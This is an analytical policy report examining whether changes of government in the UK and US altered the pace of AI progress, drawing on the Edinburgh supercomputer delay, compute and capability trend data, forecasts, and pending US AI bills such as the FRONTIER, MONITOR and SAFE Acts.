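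In June 2025, about ten months after shelving the project, the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh supercomputer. It also promised an extra £1 billion to expand the country's AI computing power twentyfold (UK Government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*).

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, expects the supercomputer to be on in December 2027 and open to researchers in early 2028 (*DSIT's investment in research infrastructure*, 2026). The original plan was to start installation in 2025, so the project is roughly two to three years behind. The machine will probably be slower than planned, reaching exascale speed only in the best case.

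| Step | Original plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of Edinburgh | October 2023 | June 2025 |
| Installation or switch-on | Installation from 2025 | Switch-on in December 2027 |
| Speed | Exascale | Exascale only in the best case |
| Announced cost | £800 million | Up to £750 million, including five years of operation |

The election caused at most part of the delay. Officials had drafted a first business case by August 2019, according to a timeline that EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, presented to the Foundation for Science and Technology. Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 recommended a better plan for such computers, and the 2023 review recommended having an exascale machine by 2026. Three Conservative prime ministers held office between the first review and the 2024 election, but none of their governments signed a contract for one. The existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2,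 had opened 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed more testing than expected.

Auditors attribute the 2024 cancellation to short-term affordability problems. Ian Chapman, who now runs UKRI, similarly told MPs in June 2026 that there had not been enough room in the budget (Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026)). A reelected Conservative government would have had to find the same money. If it had done so at once, the change of government delayed the project by two years or more. If it had also postponed the decision until the next multiyear budget, the change caused little or no delay. The ten months between shelving and restoring the project are a reasonable middle estimate of the delay, but they leave out the time it took to restart. UKRI did not launch the purchase until July 2026, 13 months after the funding was restored.

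The university's earlier spending limited the damage. The National Audit Office says the machine can start in 2027 only because Edinburgh had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection, which can take several years to install. Builders broke ground on the enlarged computer room in June 2026, and EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) gives autumn 2027 as the completion date. They finished the steel frame in September (EPCC, *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026). EPCC (2026) said in its autumn newsletter that the building was on schedule and that EPCC expected to announce the winning supplier in early 2027.

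The gap is already affecting researchers. ARCHER2 (2026) gave November 20, 2026, as the machine's last day of service, about 13 months before its replacement starts. Chapman told MPs that several smaller computers would together offer more capacity than ARCHER2, so users should notice no gap. Parsons, whose center runs ARCHER2, called the decision to close it so early inexplicable. Both may be right, because even with enough capacity, scientists would still have to move their software to a temporary machine and then move it again. Parsons also sees one benefit in the delay, which has given scientists more time to adapt their programs to the new machine's type of chip.

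AI research fared better than the Edinburgh project, which is meant for scientific simulation as well as AI. The £300 million that was kept in 2024 supported the AI Research Resource, whose first two computers are in Bristol and Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarizes an evaluation that called the speed of the setup "remarkable." Researchers at 43 universities used the machines for 414 projects, and capacity met demand during the period studied, though it is now becoming tight. The government has since promised more than the £500 million it shelved, so the net effect for AI may be a larger expansion that started later.

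Starting later matters because demand for AI computing is growing fast. Salmon reports a forecast that British demand will rise from 33–40 billion hours a year on a standard chip to 1.1 trillion by 2031, doubling about once a year. At that rate, a computer of fixed size that opens two years late would meet a quarter of the share of demand it would have met on time. But the same forecasters estimate that national facilities meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced computing. Companies and universities get the rest elsewhere, and British researchers can also use Europe's largest public machines. The delay therefore held back some British scientists much more than it held back AI.

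As veto-player theory predicts, a British government with a large majority could stop a project in a month and revive it in less than a year. Ministers had announced that project but not funded it. The computers they had already paid for kept going.

### Sharp turns without a change of government

Most of the major changes in US AI policy came in the middle of a presidential term. Biden introduced the chip controls 21 months into his presidency and the safety order 12 months after that. The order followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which changed attitudes in Washington more than the previous election had. Brookings counted 298 AI-related bills introduced in Congress since 2017, 183 of them after ChatGPT's release.

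Trump's position on AI risk moved almost as abruptly in the fall of 2026, with no election to explain it. On September 14 he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he created an AI task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

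*Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." His administration's rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day. The statement is so far only announced policy, while the chip rule is binding. Comparing only the last year of one president with the first year of the next would miss that rule.

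### What forecasters expected in 2024

Before the November 2024 election, several analysts predicted what each candidate would do about AI, and they were fairly accurate about what would happen to existing policies.

| Prediction for a Trump victory | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trump would revoke Biden's safety order | Brookings, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought parts of it might survive | He revoked it on his first day |
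| Chip controls on China would continue or tighten | Brookings and the Foreign Policy Research Institute | They continued, but he loosened them in 2025 and tightened them in 2026 |
| Limits on US investment in Chinese technology would survive | Foreign Policy Research Institute | Congress wrote similar limits into law |
| Elon Musk would gain influence, which would hurt OpenAI | Axios' *Election outcome has two different worlds for AI* | Musk left the government in May 2025, and OpenAI announced a huge data center project at the White House the day after the inauguration |
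| States would write most of the new rules | Axios | California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the largest AI developers |

The forecasters did worst on chips, the policy most likely to affect pace. They expected Trump to be at least as strict as Biden because both had been tough on China, and none of them foresaw a president allowing exports in return for a share of the revenue. Friedland, writing after the vote, also thought a rollback of the 2022 controls unlikely. He was right that the framework would stay, but the H200 decision let China buy a chip that Biden's rules had blocked.

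Predictions about Congress were more accurate. Axios called any technology legislation a long shot. Shortly after the election, ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations* called it an open question whether Congress would want to pass any AI law, but reported continuing interest in action against sexual images made without consent. Congress passed a law on such images in 2025 but had not passed a broad AI law by early December 2026.

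Axios also predicted that, whoever won, the companies building AI would probably keep making the most consequential decisions about it. A prediction about rules would miss some government interventions, such as the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Axios had warned that Trump tended to reward loyalty and punish critics. Neither Axios nor the other forecasters estimated how much faster or slower AI would advance under one candidate than under the other.

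## Trend data: whether the pace of AI moved when governments changed

Even without a comparison group of AI developers, researchers can plot the trend in AI progress until a new president took office and check whether it changes afterward. This weaker test is possible for January 2021, when Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump, and January 2025, when Trump returned to office.

| Measure | Around January 2021 | Around January 2025 | Where the trend bent |
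|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | One trend since 2020, 5× a year | Same trend | No reported bend |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | No figures | 6× a year in 2023, 2.5× since 2024 | Around the start of 2024 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | No comparable series | Estimates from 3× to 6× a year | Unknown |
| Length of tasks that AI can finish | Only two models before this date | Doubling every 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023, 89 from 2024 | Around October 2024 |
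| Epoch Capabilities Index | No data before 2022 | 6 points a year for older types of model, 14 for newer ones | Between April and September 2024 |
| Capital spending by four large companies | Up by about a third a year | Flat in 2023, then up about 60% a year | Early 2024 |

Most of these measures start too late to test whether the pace of AI changed in January 2021. Where the data allow a test of January 2025, the trends changed months before the inauguration.

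### Who pays

In theory, a change of government should least affect a field with many private funders, and frontier AI has many. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates the computing capacity of five of the top developers, all of them companies.

Nobody seems to publish the government's share of spending on frontier models, but it must be small. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. NSF's budget, which covers research across the sciences, is less than 1% of that. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million equals about seven hours of AI capital spending at the current rate.

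These comparisons leave out classified programs and the tax code. The Republican Congress elected in 2024 passed a law in July 2025 that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. That makes data centers cheaper, so the change of government may have increased AI spending outside research budgets.

Governments also paid for much of the university research that companies now build on. If Popp's lags for energy research apply to AI, a cut to university grants in 2026 would have its largest effect on patents in the late 2030s.

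### Compute, efficiency and capital spending

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (error range fourfold to sixfold), doubling about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI fits one line to the whole period and reports no change in the growth rate in 2025.

However, outsiders have to estimate most of these figures. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The size of the largest run is therefore a poor guide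 to how fast the best models are improving.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long this compute requirement takes to halve: eight, six and seven and a half months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which halves the requirement in less than five months.

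The newest estimate is the fastest, but that doesn't show progress sped up around January 2025. The estimates use different methods and cover different years, and none compares the periods before and after an inauguration.

Growth in chip supply slowed too early for the change of government to be the cause. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Policies adopted in January 2025 would also take time to affect supply. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so the largest sites that opened in 2025 and 2026 were mostly under way before Trump returned to office.

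Capital spending also turned upward before the election. According to their annual reports, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $155 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then about $250 billion in 2024. They spent about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Spending therefore grew about as fast in 2024, under Biden, as in 2025, under Trump, and is planned to grow somewhat faster in 2026. It had also risen by about a third a year in 2020 and 2021, but much of that paid for Amazon's warehouses during the pandemic.

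Future changes in the trend may have nothing to do with politics either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that capital spending at five large cloud companies is on course to exceed the cash they earn from operations by the end of 2026, so further growth will depend more on lenders and investors. Training runs have also become longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). A slowdown caused by this limit could easily coincide with the next change of president in January 2029.

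### Task length and the capability index

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

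The data from before January 2021 cover only two models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are too few to fit a meaningful trend. There are more data for later years, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023 onward and every 89 days from 2024 onward.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time on METR's older set of tasks at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By those figures, progress in Trump's first months would have been 37% faster than in Biden's last year. But a single year contains only a handful of record-setting models, and Epoch AI looked for the point where METR's trend changed and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, before the election.

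Time horizons may also exaggerate how fast AI improved before the inauguration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The leading models therefore covered most of the easier 2-to-30-minute range in Biden's last year. Correcting for this would make progress after January 2025 look faster by comparison, but it wouldn't show that the new government was the reason.

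The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale. Its best score rose about 6 points a year for older models and has risen 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, eight weeks before the election. Epoch AI looked for a break in the index's trend and found that its growth sped up by 90% in April 2024.

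The index can also show whether the new trend changed after the inauguration. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of models. That is a gain of 11.3 points in 11 months, or about 12 a year. Given the error ranges of the two scores, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 19 points a year, so the scores are compatible with no change in the trend.

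Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the role of reasoning models more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of math tests), a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

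Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate. The test gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. It also warns that other abilities may have improved less than programming and math, where answers are easy to check automatically and therefore easy to train on.

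Naam (2026) makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing time horizons estimated from ECI scores with company data on real research work. Naam finds that at 80% reliability the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, which also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If progress is slower on real work than on tests, all the growth rates above are too high, but this affects the years before and after the inauguration alike.

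### The speed-up since late 2025

Progress at one leading company, Anthropic, accelerated again during Trump's second term. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

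The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

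The acceleration started about nine months after Trump took office, and the dispute over its cause is about technology rather than policy. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance, such as models writing code and running experiments, accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, and Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's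 staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding that faster growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration (reported by Lorica, 2026, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), because Tadepalli counts the computing power used for experiments.

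Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to research labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Under that formula, halving the compute for experiments would slow software progress by 27%. A government that restricted chips or electricity could therefore slow AI research even if AI models do most of the research labor.

### How large an effect would show

METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with an error range of 107 to 161 days, so the true speed of progress could be about 20% higher or lower. Comparing two presidential terms requires two such estimates. If each has an independent error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, about 0.29, or a factor of 1.33. A new government's policies would have to slow progress by about a quarter before the difference exceeded this error.

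| Slowdown | New doubling time | Delay after one year | Delay after four years | Would it show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 days | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | No |
| 25% | 175 days | 3 months | 12 months | Barely |
| 50% | 262 days | 6 months | 24 months | Yes |

A government could thus slow AI by 20% for a whole term, putting it almost ten months behind, and the trend data would probably not show it. This assumes that each term has as many good measurements as METR had for 2023 to early 2026. A test for a change of pace in January 2025 that uses only METR's January 2026 data has one year of results after that date, so the change would have to be larger to be detected.

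The errors may be smaller than METR's range suggests, because METR measures many models on the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually hard, every model's measured horizon is too short, but the growth between models hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

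But the choice of tasks matters more. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, with no change in the pace of AI itself. If METR had switched task sets on inauguration day, progress would have seemed to speed up by 26%.

A one-time delay is just as hard to see. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers about four months of progress below the estimate and about five months above it. Newer models are even harder to measure, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also warns that measuring progress is becoming more difficult.

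Choosing the date of a break after seeing the data makes the estimated change in trend less reliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic estimated the jump in capability that came with its Claude Mythos Preview model. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Inauguration dates avoid this problem because nobody chose them to fit the data.

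OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published another measure, pretraining loss, that might allow a finer test. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. As Kaplan points out, it leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It would therefore miss most of what sped up in 2024. OpenAI's curve also starts with GPT-3.5, released in 2022, so it doesn't cover the January 2021 change of government.

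### Effects that leave no bend

Like noise, an acceleration from another cause can hide the effect of a policy. If AI assistance doubled the speed of progress and a new government's policies cut that speed by a quarter, progress would still be 1.5 times as fast as before. The chart would show a sharp acceleration, so the policies would look harmless.

Delays can also hide an effect. Visa fees and canceled university grants would reduce the number of trained researchers over several years, while data center permits would affect computing power only after construction. A test that ends in 2026 would miss most of these effects. Companies may also have acted in anticipation of the change of government before Trump took office, which would move some of the effect into the "before" period, as early uncertainty may have done in stem cell research.

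Conversely, a change in the trend in early 2025 would not have proved that the change of government caused it, because developers had started work before the election on several major reasoning models that they released in the following months.

### China and open-weight models

A comparison group would help with many of these problems, and China seems an obvious candidate because the same party has governed it since 1949. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If a change of government had slowed US companies, the gap should have narrowed afterward.

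But US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips, so a wider gap could mean either that US companies had sped up or that the controls had slowed Chinese ones. Chinese developers also learn from US models and papers, so a US slowdown might slow both countries and leave the gap unchanged.

Chance events can also look like effects of a change of government. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 brought China much closer to the frontier, so a simple test for a break in the trend on that date would find one, even though DeepSeek had trained the model while Biden was in office.

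Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a weak comparison group for the same reason. Their developers use techniques that the leading companies discovered, so they don't show how AI would have developed without US policy. The group has also changed. Meta, a US company, built many of the best open-weight models until 2024, and Chinese companies have built most of them since. A change in the gap between open-weight and leading US models could therefore reflect a change in who builds the open-weight models.

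Neither comparison would meet the standard Furman and colleagues set in their study of stem cells. AI has no equivalent of RNAi, their comparison field, because nearly every serious developer in the world depends on US chips, US research or both.

### Has any US government tried to slow AI?

One reading of these trends is that the pace of AI hardly depends on who governs. Progress did not slow when either president took office, and the accelerations of 2024 and late 2025 have plausible technical causes. Companies pay for nearly all the work and compete hard with one another, and in theory a change of government has the least effect under those conditions.

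Another reading is that no US government has changed policy enough for an effect to show in the data. Biden asked companies only for reports in his safety order, Trump revoked the order, and both presidents encouraged data centers. Since the two governments treated domestic developers almost alike, similar trends under both are to be expected.

The data rule out a halving of the speed of progress after the 2025 change of government, but not a slowdown or speedup of 10 or 20%. If progress had halved, ECI would have risen by about 7 points a year instead of 12, which is just outside the error range for 2025.

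The second reading is the safer guide to what would happen if a government did try to slow AI. Evidence that mild policies left the trend roughly unchanged is a weak basis for predicting the effects of a cap on training runs or a freeze on new data centers, because neither has been in force.

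## Forecasts and proposed laws: how a future election could change the pace of AI

The three major AI bills now before Congress would all let the US government block dangerous models, and one would also let it limit how fast models improve. The government has never had these legal powers. If any of the bills passes, the choice of president will probably matter more for the pace of AI than it did in 2021 or 2025. The next presidential election is on November 7, 2028, and the winner takes office on January 20, 2029.

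Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, so new laws will need their support from January 2027. This was not a change of government, since Trump remains president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

A new president could affect AI developers through six main channels. The last column gives rough estimates of the effects, two of which come from simple calculations explained below.

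| Channel | Legal basis | Time needed | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for foreign labs | Export law already in force | Weeks | One Chinese lab expects its major releases to come half as often |
| Data centers and electricity | Mostly state and local decisions; Congress for a national freeze | About two years before a freeze is fully felt | Software progress up to a third slower after a year without growth in computing power |
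| Foreign researchers | Immigration law already in force | Days | About 6% slower if a company lost a tenth of its research labor |
| Permission to train or release | A new law | 18 months after passage under one bill | Possibly the largest, but nobody has estimated it |
| Government purchases | Procurement law already in force | Days or weeks | Small |
| Liability | Courts now, or a new law | Years | Unknown |

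### Chips and the Chinese labs

The Commerce Department can put an export rule into force before collecting public comments. The best available estimate of what such a rule can do comes from the department's November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall at least six months further behind its old schedule every year, though it would lose less if each release improved more.

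That estimate comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter and describes a complete cutoff, which the rule may not achieve. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of US companies' own actions. Z.AI, another Chinese lab, missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. One of the sources blamed this partly on better US safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

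Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. That is only two months more than the average lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so even a successful rule might not change the gap much.

Evasion could shrink the effect further. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, a claim Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that the lab had signed a deal for 32 servers containing banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover about 256 chips, far too few to train a leading model.

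Some of the computing power that Chinese labs lose will go to other companies. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are sounding out US clients, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in the weeks after October. The rule therefore probably slows AI more in China than worldwide.

### Data centers and foreign researchers

A president can offer federal land and speed up federal permits, but states, counties and utilities make most decisions about where data centers go and how they get power. A national freeze on data center construction would require an act of Congress. According to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a moratorium on building data centers until strong regulations are in place.

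A freeze that began in early 2029 would take about two years to have its full effect, because companies would presumably finish the sites they had already started. Suppose a lab's computing power for experiments then stayed flat for a year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, by the end of that year the lab would be improving its software about 34% more slowly than it otherwise would. This is an upper limit, because companies could put newer chips into old buildings or build abroad.

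Immigration law lets a president restrict the entry of foreigners by proclamation, so this channel is much faster. Under the same formula, a lab that lost a tenth of its research labor would improve its software about 6% more slowly. The slowdown may be smaller at the largest labs, which can hire abroad and increasingly rely on AI models to do research.

### Three bills in Congress

The bills grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that was heavily criticized because it would have overridden state laws. On July 23, 2026, a bipartisan group introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists the sponsors. The narrower bill would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the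 Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In November, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a revised version that Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

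| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Government approval before each release | Government safety standards and power to block a release |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
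| Limits on the speed of improvement | No | No | Yes |

A three-month approval period for every model would delay each release by three months, but models would keep improving at the same rate. A rule that also delays a company's own use of its models could slow progress more, because companies now use their best models to build the next ones. SAFE would require tests before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities," the only provision in the three bills aimed directly at pace. If such a limit halved the speed of progress, the field would end a four-year term two years behind where it would otherwise have been.

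Hashim and colleagues report a start date only for SAFE. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, between the election and the inauguration. Trump's officials would write the first rules, and the next president's officials would decide whether to enforce them. The president can fire the commerce secretary, so a new president could tighten or loosen the limits without asking Congress.

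SAFE is far from certain to pass. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far. The bill was only an outline when Sara Jacobs's office announced the plan on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

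### Slowing down without a law

Companies and the White House have already tried to slow AI without legislation or a change of government. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI promised that month to develop AI more slowly, and OpenAI suspended work on training its strongest models. On September 29 the heads of the leading companies signed a safety accord with Trump. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the administration's views had been changing since April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities.

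The White House's AI task force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Until Congress passes such a law, the next president could drop the approach as easily as Trump dropped Biden's safety order. Nobody seems to have estimated how much the September pledges slowed the companies, so the pledges aren't yet evidence that voluntary limits work.

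A request without legal force can also fail. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, a December 2026 item on the news site Digg, summarizes a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The two companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Both have said they favor slowing down in general, so their response suggests that even a company that supports a slowdown may refuse a specific limit.

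### State laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

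Reports and audits cost a company with billions in revenue very little, so these laws should barely affect the pace of AI development. States are now considering stronger measures. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a state shutdown power would reach most of the leading US developers whoever was president.

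Federal law could take that power away. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the original draft could override all three state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws set a revenue threshold only for their category of large developers. A federal law that overrode the states would make the pace of AI depend more on one presidential election. The three current bills would leave states free to set stricter rules, so a new president who wanted to loosen the rules would have less effect.

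### Government purchases and liability

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the clearest test of what a government can do as a customer. The designation remains in force while Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Hashim and colleagues, investors valued the company at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, less than two months after the court's ruling. Anthropic may have lost government customers because of the designation, but it could still raise the money it needs for research.

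Liability works more slowly because courts usually take years to settle how a new rule applies. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. A lab facing such claims might test its models for longer or withhold some from the public. A president mainly influences whether the law passes and which judges interpret it.

### Few forecasts depend on the election

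Forecasters could measure an election's expected effect on the pace of AI by predicting that pace separately for each possible winner, but they seem to have made almost no such predictions. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, ran a tournament on the 2024 election that invited forecasts conditional on the winner (Metaculus' *2024 Electoral Consequences* (2024)). The closest published question on AI concerns the debates and public opinion.

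| Question | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will concern about AI go mainstream in the US, given whether both candidates discussed AI in the 2024 debates? | Metaculus, 2023–2024 | Median April 2026 |
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 presidential election? | 161 on Metaculus, June 2026 | 61% |
| Will a 2028 presidential candidate run on pausing or nationalizing AGI? | A small market on Manifold, April 2025 | 16% |
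| Will the US and China have joined an AI regulation treaty by 2030? | 22 on Metaculus, August 2025 | 16% |

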